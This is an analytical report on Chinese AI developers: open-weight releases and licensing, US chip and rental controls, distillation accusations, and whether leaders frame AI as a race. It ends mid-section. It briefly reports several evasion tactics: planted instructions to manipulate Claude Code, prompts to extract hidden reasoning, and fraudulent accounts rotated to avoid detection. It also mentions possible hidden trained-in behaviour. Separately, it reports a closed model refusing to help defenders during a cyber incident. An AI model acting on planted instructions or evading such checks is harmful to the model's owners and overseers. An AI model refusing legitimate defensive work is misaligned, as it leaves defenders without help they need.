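- The delivery company DoorDash gave "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, according to its chief technology officer, Andy Fang.
- Thinking Machines, an AI start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own open model, Inkling.

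These examples show that Moonshot's models reached influential users, but not that Moonshot earned much from them. A company can depend heavily on a downloaded model without paying its developer. Foreign users' enthusiasm would be worth little to a Chinese developer if they left as soon as it asked them to pay.

### The Kimi K3 release

Moonshot was short of chips even before K3. Soon after releasing K2.5 in early 2026, it had to tighten its API limits. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reported that, to get priority, some business customers offered to commit to spending tens of millions of dollars and to guarantee payment in advance.

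K3 was at first available only through Moonshot. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot had already promised to publish the weights by 27 July, so that week's shortage cannot have been why it decided to release them, though the earlier shortage may have been.

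Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that open weights let a developer use computing capacity that other companies have paid for. He thought US chip controls made publishing models more attractive to Chinese companies but didn't fully explain why they do it.

Moonshot published K3 on 27 July, as promised, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It also released a technical report and some of its training software. In *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day"), the company wrote that open-weight models make AI easier to obtain, encourage innovation and give users more control over their data. It also called a broad, open ecosystem the best setting for a technology as consequential as AGI.

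#### The licence

The Kimi K3 licence is less generous than the announcement. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, compared it with the licence for Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025. K2 had the MIT licence with an added condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the name "Kimi K2".

K3's licence adds a condition for companies that sell access to AI models as a service. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, it must sign an agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially. All the group's revenue counts towards the threshold, not only what it earns from K3. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and expects almost every cloud platform that resells models to exceed it. Other companies can use K3 internally or build it into their products without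 paying.

Willison credits Moonshot for calling K3 "open weight" and not "open source". The Chinese announcement makes the same distinction and uses 开源 ("open source") only for the training software.

#### The hosts

Few users can run K3 themselves. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, while a standard server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 0.64 terabytes of chip memory, so just holding the model would take three servers. Most users therefore depend on a host, a company that runs the model and sells access to it.

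On the day of the release, Willison found seven providers offering K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The Chinese company Chinasoft International said in July that it had agreed to share revenue with Moonshot, according to Outlook Business. NVIDIA offers K3 as a trial service and still lists the licence as "Modified MIT", a name Moonshot has dropped.

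The largest American cloud companies took longer. In late August, China Economic Review's *China's Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of what the three companies earned from K3. The talks were at an early stage and might not lead to a deal.

A company short of chips would want such a deal because it brings in money from demand the company can't meet itself. Suppose customers want 2.5 billion output tokens an hour at $15 per million, but Moonshot can produce only 1 billion. On its own, it takes in $15,000 an hour. If other hosts sell the remaining 1.5 billion at the same price and pay Moonshot 30%, it receives another $6,750 an hour, which raises its revenue by 45% without additional chips.

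The deal is less attractive when Moonshot has spare chips. If a million output tokens cost it $8 to produce, it makes $7 when it serves a customer itself but only $4.50 when the customer goes to another host.

The licence is also evidence against Liang's claim that open source does not affect revenue, at least for a company that charges as much as Moonshot. Moonshot's managers evidently expected other hosts to earn money from K3 and wanted a share. DeepSeek would gain less from such a clause because its prices leave other hosts a smaller margin.

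#### The legal risk

Asking hosts for money has made Moonshot's US business easier to block. Hosts of earlier Kimi models could download the weights and start selling access without contacting the company. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thought it unclear whether courts would let the government ban this, because they might treat a download as information, which is exempt from some of the government's powers over trade.

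The US Department of Commerce can block certain transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries, and a contract that pays Moonshot is clearly a transaction. Sanctions on Moonshot would also make the contract illegal for American companies.

Moonshot has nevertheless continued to release the weights of its best models. It first offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API, then released the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Huawei said its AI systems would support the model, so hosts will be able to run it without Nvidia's chips.

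### Companies that keep their best models closed

ByteDance published a smaller model, Seed-OSS, in August 2025, but it has kept its main Doubao models closed. It has a popular chatbot and a large cloud business, so it does not need other companies to spread its models. It also has more to lose, because if it published Doubao-1.5 Pro, which has a reported gross margin of 50%, another host with the same costs could charge 30% less and still make a profit. Liang, however, told investors that he could see no benefit to ByteDance in keeping its models closed.

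Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but has offered some of the strongest only through its own cloud, which brings in revenue and gets customers used to its platform. Chinese lab leaders told Graylin and colleagues that this was a business decision, not a technical or political one. Eddie Wu promised in March 2026 to stick to an open-source strategy, but that does not necessarily mean publishing every model.

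Baidu changed its position more publicly. In April 2024 Robin Li told developers at its annual conference that open-source models would keep falling further behind. That July, at the World AI Conference, he called them an "IQ tax", a Chinese expression for something only a fool would pay for. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu announced that it would publish its Ernie 4.5 models. Li told investors that DeepSeek had shown how much opening the best models could help adoption. Baidu published them on 30 June, but Ernie 5.0, presented that November, was again available only through Baidu's own services.

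Companies seem most willing to release the weights of their best models when they need attention, and less willing when they already have customers to protect. Tencent is a partial exception, because it already had WeChat's users and still released Hy4's weights. But its models had attracted less attention than Qwen or DeepSeek, so it also stood to gain from the release.

DeepSeek will be the most interesting test because it is already famous and now wants more income from business customers. Liang's promise to publish even the strongest model is also more cautious in Wu's text of the investor meeting, where that model "may also be open-sourced".

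### What the Chinese government wants

Chinese state policy supports openness, which gives companies another reason to keep publishing models. It cannot explain why they started, because they did so before openness became a prominent part of that policy. Alibaba's Qwen team started in August 2023, and Liang made his promise to Waves in July 2024. Kristy Loke, who wrote one part of Graylin and colleagues' report, traces the government's interest in open innovation to the US sanctions of 2018, but says officials gave openness a more central place in AI policy after DeepSeek released V3 in late 2024.

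Xi Jinping made the policy explicit at the World AI Conference in July 2026, where Krywko reported that he called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" and for the world to prevent a "new historical injustice in AI". The day before the conference opened, 29 countries had signed the founding agreement of a China-backed, Shanghai-based AI cooperation organisation. Loke interprets Xi's "openness" as including sharing expertise and infrastructure with other countries, so China could pursue it even if companies published fewer weights.

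Lab leaders at the conference said that the government had not pressed them to close their models. That same month, however, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. The officials had already met large technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most capable models, including unreleased ones. Graylin thought the accounts might differ because the lab leaders did not know of the plans, because officials disagreed among themselves, or because the planned limits were narrower than a general move to closed weights.

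The commerce ministry's draft rules of 16 October 2026 point to narrower limits. They list 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and that other open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that it wanted to prevent misuse.

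The exemption may not help a company release a new model, because the model is not yet public. The company would presumably have to apply for a licence if the model involved a listed technology. By contrast, the draft does not cover foreign customers who use a model through a website, an app or an API. The draft could therefore make it easier to sell access to a closed model abroad than to publish an open one, despite Xi's praise for openness.

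Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the government adopts a final list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Tencent and Moonshot both published major models about three weeks after the draft appeared, so the draft has not stopped open releases. If officials blocked a company from publishing its best model, that would be the first clear case of state policy overriding commercial choice.

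### American objections and the replies

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objects to open weights in general. After K3's launch, he wrote on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he described as "a dystopian hellscape". He also acknowledged that K3 seemed to be a very good model. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument. It keeps its best models closed, although it too publishes some open ones.

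Chan partly answers Ball's apparent concern that nobody will pay to develop a product that everyone can copy. He told Krywko that open developers still make money from subscriptions and API sales, and K3's licence gives Moonshot another source of income. But this income may not be enough. According to Fortune, Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was a little over $200 million when it raised $2 billion from investors in May 2026. Investors, more than customers, were paying for its next models, and they will eventually want a return.

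James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, worries that open weights do not reveal what data a developer used for training, and he warned that a model might somehow send users' data back to its maker. The weights cannot do this without other software to connect them to the internet, and a company can run the model on computers with no outside connection. It is much harder to rule out that training has taught the model some hidden behaviour, especially if it works as an agent with access to the company's files and the internet.

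In a report on 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese models a security risk, naming Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as examples. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the United States to develop more open models of its own, so they object to Chinese models in particular and would not agree with Ball that openness itself is the danger. Chan had similarly said in July that it would be a mistake for American labs to give up on open weights.

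Chinese state media had answered this kind of criticism before the chairs published their report. A Global Times article, republished by People's Daily as *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026), presented Moonshot's talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google as evidence of a rift between Washington and the market. The talks suggest that large American companies saw demand for K3, but a popular product can still be risky, so that demand doesn't answer the security objection.

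Loke offers a better reply, based on a cyber incident involving OpenAI that Hugging Face disclosed in July. A closed American model refused to help with the defence, so the defenders used Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 instead. An organisation that runs an open model itself does not depend on another company's rules in an emergency. However, attackers gain the same freedom, and nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it.

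The House chairs also warned that removing Chinese models later would take years. That is more plausible for some companies than for others. DoorDash could probably send its routine tasks to another model fairly quickly, but Cursor used Kimi to build its own product and might have to repeat much of that work.

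## How they respond to US limits on chips and services and to accusations of copying

Washington has limited what Chinese developers can buy since 2022, though its objections to Chinese models are fairly new. OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse to serve Chinese customers, and both accuse Chinese companies of training on their models' outputs without permission. Chinese AI leaders talk quite openly about chips. They treated the loss of American services as a chance to win customers and have said almost nothing about the accusations.

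### More money than chips

In October 2022 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to Chinese customers. Nvidia then made the H800, a version for China with slower connections between chips, and the government banned that too in October 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

Liang told Waves in July 2024 that the problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips, according to ChinaTalk's translation. Two years later, he was raising 50 billion yuan and still had trouble getting chips. In Wu's text of the leaked investor meeting, Liang says the purchasing department would have done an "awesome job" if it managed to spend 20 billion that year. He said he wanted as many chips as he could get at a reasonable price, but they were hard to find and he refused to pay extremely high prices.

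The number of chips DeepSeek already has is unclear. In its introduction to the 2024 interview, ChinaTalk cites a guess by Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation. DeepSeek had publicly acknowledged only 10,000 older A100s. Even if Patel was right, DeepSeek could have bought many of the Hopper chips legally, because that generation includes the H800, which Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023.

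### Huawei's chips

Liang's opinion of Chinese chips improved greatly between the two conversations. In 2024 he said that many Chinese chip projects struggled because they lacked a supporting technical community and had only second-hand information. In May 2026 he told investors that the hardware and its software had no problems, and that production capacity was the only obstacle. He expected proof of this by about May 2027.

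The software matters because most AI programs rely on CUDA, the programming platform that Nvidia introduced in 2007. A company that switches to Huawei has to adapt its programs, find faults and wait for Huawei to fix them. Liang thought this had become easier because AI could now write much of the code and the bans had forced everyone in China to use Chinese chips. He admitted that replacing Nvidia would be hard if he could still buy its chips normally.

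According to the transcript, Liang also said that DeepSeek had written a programming tool called TileLang and used it for V3, so it already barely depended on Nvidia's software. Researchers at Peking University actually created TileLang, and DeepSeek publicly adopted it in 2025 with V3.2. But his basic point about relying less on Nvidia holds, since a program written with such a tool is easier to move to another company's chips.

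DeepSeek's earlier work with Huawei's chips went less smoothly than Liang's account suggests. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips and met persistent technical problems. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the model. The problems may have disappeared in the nine months before Liang spoke to investors. He also had a reason to sound confident, because investors asked more about training on Chinese chips than about anything else, according to ChinaTalk.

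Even with perfect software, Huawei's chips are slower. Liang said four Huawei cards equal one Nvidia card, but he didn't specify the models or the task. He also said Huawei's 950 "supernode", which links many chips into one computer, could fully replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price. Both statements can be true if Huawei links about four times as many chips and charges at most a quarter as much for each.

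Graylin and colleagues give reasons to doubt the claim about price. Engineers they met in Shanghai in July 2026 described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the best international ones, and one rated them below Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Graylin thought that linking thousands of weaker chips was an expensive but workable way to train models. The approach was much less effective, in Graylin's view, at lowering the cost of each token a model generates, which is a serious drawback for companies that compete on price.

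Liang's four-to-one ratio can be used to estimate the shortage. According to ChinaTalk, Liang said Huawei had allocated 16,000 Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies.

1. At four to one, 16,000 Huawei chips do the work of 4,000 Nvidia chips.
2. Liang said that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take about 50,000 GB300 chips.
3. DeepSeek would therefore need about 200,000 Huawei chips, or 12.5 times its allocation.

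The estimate is rough because Liang may not have had the GB300 in mind when he gave the ratio. But even at a more favourable ratio of two to one, DeepSeek would have only 16% of what it needed.

Other companies are also moving some of their training to Chinese chips. In January 2026, Zhipu said it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei's hardware. By November, Alibaba was training its next Qwen model on chips it had designed itself.

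### Non-compliant chips and data centres abroad

In ChinaTalk's account of the meeting, Liang said DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than other companies did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He said DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry.

This was a surprising thing to tell investors, and it does not appear in the section on chips in Wu's text. Liang may have meant chips that reach China in breach of US rules, or chips that Chinese officials do not want companies to buy. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary on the ChinaTechNews site, notes that Beijing has reacted to the US restrictions by rejecting Nvidia. Either way, a company with foreign shareholders and customers, like Alibaba or Tencent, would have more to lose than DeepSeek.

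Chinese companies can also use Nvidia's chips without bringing them into China. Graylin and colleagues found that training frontier models still relies largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, such as the GB300, in data centres run by partners abroad. The United States bars Nvidia from selling these chips to Chinese companies, but until November 2026 its rules were less strict about renting them.

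On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, probably to train its models. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he called this a breach of US export rules and that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. A week later, a commentary on the site said that neither company had answered publicly and that it was unclear whether the claim was true.

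The US government then restricted renting as well. Since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips have required a licence if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources saying Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses rental access entirely.

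That is consistent with Moonshot's record, since K2, K2.5 and K3 came out about six months apart. Longer intervals would leave Moonshot further behind even if each new model were as good for its time as the last. Suppose every Kimi model is seven months behind the best American one at release. Just before its replacement arrives, it would be 13 months behind if Moonshot releases a model every six months, and 19 months behind if it releases one a year. This is the worst case, because the rule requires licences rather than banning all rentals, and Moonshot's sources may have wanted to show how much harm the rule would do.

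### The loss of American services

OpenAI has never officially offered its services in mainland China, but many Chinese developers used its API anyway. In June 2024 it emailed them to say that it would block traffic from unsupported countries starting on 9 July. Reuters reported that Chinese companies began trying to win over these users almost immediately. Baidu offered free help with switching and extra tokens to match a customer's OpenAI usage. Alibaba's cloud business also offered free tokens and help. Zhipu announced a "Special Migration Program", saying that its GLM models matched OpenAI's range of products and that it had developed the technology itself.

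These offers cost the companies little because the price war had made many Chinese models free or nearly free a month earlier. Not everyone needed the offers, because Microsoft said its customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud.

Anthropic already excluded customers in China. In September 2025 it also stopped serving companies anywhere that are more than half owned by companies based in China or another unsupported country, so a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary lost access too. Anthropic worried that governments could force such companies to share data, and that the companies could distill Claude to develop competing models. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

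Zhipu again responded with an offer, this time giving Claude users free tokens and a programming plan at about a seventh of Claude's price. Switching was easy because Zhipu and Moonshot had designed their APIs to accept requests in Anthropic's format. A programmer could keep using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and connect it to a Chinese model by changing an address and a password.

The Chinese companies thus gained a selling point at home and, after Anthropic's change, among Chinese-owned businesses abroad. Nobody has published figures on how many customers switched. Customers determined to keep using American models often could. The September 2026 advisory from three US agencies describes a grey market of resellers, known as transfer stations, that hide where a request comes from. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarizes the advisory.

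### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions or tasks and collects the answers. The developer throws out the bad answers, often with automatic checks, and trains another model to produce the good ones. Researchers call the first model the teacher and the second the student. If the teacher's weights are public, the student can also learn from the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next token. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the finished text.

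Many AI companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the technique widely used and legitimate. The dispute is about distilling another company's models without permission. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models.

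Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which AsiaOne carried. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a Qwen model. Alibaba's own researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

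A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. A company that bought 150,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would pay $11,250 at $15 per million tokens, the price Anthropic charged for output from its mid-range Sonnet models in 2025. If it paid specialists $50 per example instead, the same number would cost $7.5 million. That saving is a strong temptation for a company as short of expert labels as DeepSeek.

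### Why it is hard to prove

Someone who has only the finished model can rarely tell what its developer trained it on. A Chinese model sometimes identifies itself as ChatGPT or Claude, but this does not prove that its developer deliberately copied them, because the internet is full of text those models wrote and any developer who trains on web pages will pick some of it up.

DeepSeek used this explanation in the most substantial reply from any of the accused companies. During peer review of the R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the model R1 was built on had learned from web pages, some of which contained answers from OpenAI's models.

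The American companies have better evidence in their logs. They can look for groups of accounts that send similar requests, share payment details or connect from related addresses, but they can't see what happens to the answers afterwards. A Chinese developer might also query Claude to compare it with its own model or to get help with programming. Outsiders can't check the logs, and publishing them would expose customers' data and help others avoid detection. The companies therefore have much stronger evidence that somebody broke their terms than of how much a particular Chinese model gained.

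### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on competition with China. Bloomberg's report, carried by the Taipei Times (2026), says that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of US labs, and that OpenAI had detected new methods for getting around its defences. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, which used a Reuters report, says that OpenAI linked some accounts to DeepSeek employees.

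Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so a single account might look like an ordinary busy customer.

Kratsios raised the issue in an April White House memo, which Axios covered in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and again in his July post about Moonshot. He wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation, which switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, and had used it to distil Anthropic's Fable for K3. Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) identifies Fable as Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time.

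The most detailed accusation came on 8 September from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Their joint advisory named six companies, including Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) and the Shanghai start-up StepFun. The table lists the agencies' claims, as The Next Web summarises them, alongside Anthropic's counts from February. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* breaks down those counts by company.

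| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | What the agencies alleged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Extraction of reasoning and training data; attempts to manipulate Claude Code with planted instructions |
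| Alibaba | Not named in February | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 for Qwen |
| StepFun | Not named in February | Extraction of reasoning and programming skills in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not named in February | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

DeepSeek is the most famous of these companies, but it accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges Anthropic counted, less than 1% of the total. Even so, 150,000 good examples would be a sizeable addition to a dataset like the one DeepSeek used in R1's main fine-tuning stage, which had about 800,000.

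American companies usually hide their models' full reasoning. According to the advisory, some of the requests were meant to recover it by asking the model to imagine and describe the thinking behind an answer it had already given. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that, according to the agencies, the Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

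The advisory also challenges the $5.6 million training cost that made DeepSeek famous, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That is true, but DeepSeek had said from the start that the figure covered only V3's final training run and excluded earlier research. Buying the answers used for distillation would probably have added little to the cost. Any real saving would have come from not having to produce equally good data another way.

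### The replies

None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's questions about the advisory. Moonshot had not answered Kratsios in July, and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters in November, although its researchers had described their use of GPT-4 in a published paper. Lawyers may have advised silence, since a detailed denial could be used against a company if the US government imposed sanctions. The companies also had less need to respond because the Chinese government was speaking on their behalf.

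On 27 July the commerce ministry called the accusations against Chinese companies baseless and a double standard, and claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, points out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice is common in both countries.

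The claim about American companies has some basis, since Thinking Machines did this with Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had published that model for others to use, which is different from taking answers from a closed model through fraudulent accounts.

The ministry argued more convincingly that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly to be copies. Initial training of a model as large as K3 takes months, so Moonshot could hardly have based that stage on Fable 5 if Fable 5 had been available for only a few weeks. But Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in post-training, which is quicker, and it could have distilled older Claude models much earlier.

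Rozen and Vicens (2026) reported in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of malicious copying of AI technology* that, after the September advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance and asked the United States to stop "making false accusations". The agencies had written that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying that the government ordered them.

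Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private. A Reuters article carried by AsiaOne describes talks in Chengdu in July, where US officials warned that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters also found that the Chinese government, in its documents, encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for industry but does not tell companies to distil American models.

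### How much distillation explains

The three agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. The US official who described the Chengdu talks said the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

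Neither side has published a measurement of how much distillation contributed to Chinese models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic has now attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese labs, but that such disclosures do not quantify this contribution. Researchers interviewed in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) complained about the lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

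Some of Chinese companies' achievements clearly did not come from distillation, which cannot supply a new architecture. DeepSeek released V2, with its cheaper design, in May 2024, months before the earliest campaign in the advisory. DeepSeek's core researchers also probably would not have spent so much time labelling data if American models could supply everything the company needed.

But distillation could explain much of the progress in agents and programming, where good examples are scarce. Anthropic said Moonshot and MiniMax had targeted those skills. Even there, a distilled model need not stay worse than the original, because it can learn the basics from the original's answers and then practise on programming tasks that a computer can check. Distilling American models would therefore keep Chinese companies behind only if they did nothing else, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent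 said in September that they "can never get ahead of us" because of it.

If American companies stopped most distillation and Chinese models then fell further behind within a year, Washington's view would look much stronger. But the November rule on overseas data centres will make such a result harder to interpret, because Chinese companies may lose computing power at the same time.

The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned that relying too heavily on distillation could hurt China too, by stifling original work and leaving developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Liang had made much the same complaint about imitation in 2024, before anyone accused DeepSeek of it.

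### Hostile, self-reliant or slower

The clearest effect of the chip restrictions is delay. DeepSeek lost time trying to train on Huawei's chips, and engineers elsewhere spend time adapting models to Chinese hardware instead of doing research. Graylin and colleagues note that supporters of the restrictions see these setbacks as the intended result. The supporters also cite projections made for the US Congress that China will not make a chip equal to Nvidia's H200, first sold in 2024, until 2028.

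The companies have become more self-reliant, though mostly because they had to. Liang's support for Huawei is partly patriotic, but he also said that Chinese chips would struggle if Nvidia's were freely available. Companies have also shown that they prefer Nvidia's chips by renting Blackwells abroad. Graylin thinks the controls do real harm, but that tightening them further will achieve less because Chinese companies have now built their operations around the shortage. Judging by the forecast for Moonshot, a rule aimed at the most important workaround could still do considerable damage.

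There is less evidence of hostility. The angriest language has come from China's commerce ministry, which accused the United States of "hegemonic behavior". Companies have usually objected to specific decisions. In January 2025, the US government put Zhipu on its Entity List of companies that need a licence to buy American technology. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

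People whom Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai in July 2026 named export controls and such listings as their main grievance, ahead of tariffs. Several also argued that scarce computing power leaves labs less for safety testing. They most often asked the United States to take companies off its lists, which Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying for. Some wanted access to the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, and others were willing to invest jointly in the United States. Although they doubted that Washington would keep an agreement, they were asking for more business with the United States.

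Huawei was not part of the request. Graylin and colleagues report that it has accepted its listing as permanent. It also has the least reason to want the chip controls lifted, since many of its Chinese customers would prefer to buy from Nvidia.

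## Whether they describe a race, compared with US developers

A company can lobby for more trade with the United States and still believe it is racing American labs. A full race framing has four parts: a named rival, a finish line, a decisive prize and a need to hurry because of them. Chinese AI leaders often name American companies and sometimes worry about time, but none of their best-documented statements has all four parts. Some texts by Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders come much closer to having all four.

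### Liang Wenfeng

Liang measures DeepSeek against the American labs, and in the leaked investor meeting he set a target of following them within six months. His staff also pay close attention to the American companies. In Wu's text, Liang says about half of them usually think OpenAI is better, apparently meaning better than Anthropic.

When explaining why DeepSeek supplies models to other companies instead of competing with their products, he also said he did not want to be a rival to "any major internet company or small business". The remark is therefore weak evidence of how he sees OpenAI.

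Liang doesn't describe a finish line or a decisive prize. He expects even the "singularity", one of the steps he describes, to be gradual, and he thinks leads are temporary.

He said that being a few months earlier or later made a difference, but he also told investors that if his team stayed together, other problems would at most make DeepSeek "half a year, a year late". He would hardly be so calm about losing a year if he believed second place was worth nothing. ChinaTalk also thought he did not sound as if he were racing against time.

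The best evidence that Chinese developers describe a race is the phrase "historic mission", which ChinaTalk found in the leaked minutes. Wu's text has "historic opportunity" instead, and both phrases concern China's dependence on foreign chips. Liang added that Nvidia was "digging its own grave". These remarks describe a national contest with a named American company, but the goal is a secure supply of chips, which China could achieve without being first to AGI.

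Liang said he had looked for investors who were "least hostile to us", because DeepSeek had harmed many people's interests. He did not say whose, and he could have meant people in China or the US. DeepSeek's prices had hurt Chinese competitors, and the release of R1 had set off a fall of about 17% in Nvidia's share price.

### Other Chinese leaders

Tang sounded the most hurried. At AGI-Next, in ChinaTalk's translation, he said large models had become a competition over speed and timing, and that after a failure "half a year may just be gone". The competitors he named were Chinese. He described Qwen, Kimi and Zhipu's own models as chasing one another, with Zhipu ahead on the day it released GLM-4.5.

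An older statement by Tang comes closer to describing a race. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* (2025) stages a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" about whether China is racing to AGI. The Believer quotes Tang as saying that Zhipu needed to plan for AGI with an "aim to lead the world". This implies foreign rivals, but not that the leader would keep its position or that everyone else would lose.

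Li Guangmi, the moderator at AGI-Next, showed more interest in a race than the speakers did. He asked how China could turn from a follower into a leader. In his keynote, Lin said he felt his team was working too hard and that being "a bit more laid-back" was not necessarily bad at such a competitive time.

Yao told the panel that the most meaningful thing China could do was teach people to use products like Claude or ChatGPT better. Since Claude might not be accessible in China, he suggested Kimi or Zhipu's models as substitutes. He was probably not trying to rouse the country against OpenAI, since his first examples were US products.

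Yang has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", according to ChinaTalk's Believer. In July 2026 a Moonshot researcher posted about a "hunger for AGI". Both phrases express strong ambition without mentioning a rival. At AGI-Next, Yang did say that Kimi K2 had scored higher than OpenAI's models on some benchmarks, but his reason for not giving up on AGI was the future of human civilisation, which could benefit no matter which company succeeded. MiniMax's Yan Junjie has compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Chinese Communists' retreat of 1934–35, which suggests endurance more than speed.

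Early in 2025, Alibaba's Eddie Wu called AGI the company's "ultimate goal". He said it would create the world's largest industry, because wages make up half of global economic output. By September he was calling AGI only a starting point. A goal that changes within months is hard to treat as the finish line of a race, and an industry that large would have room for many companies.

On the American podcast *All-In* in September 2025, Alibaba chairman Joe Tsai talked about winning in AI, but he thought the winner would be whoever adopted it fastest, even if someone else built the strongest model.

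### Amodei's case for an American lead

The clearest example of race framing by a US developer is *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1. He first argued that DeepSeek's low costs were not extraordinary.

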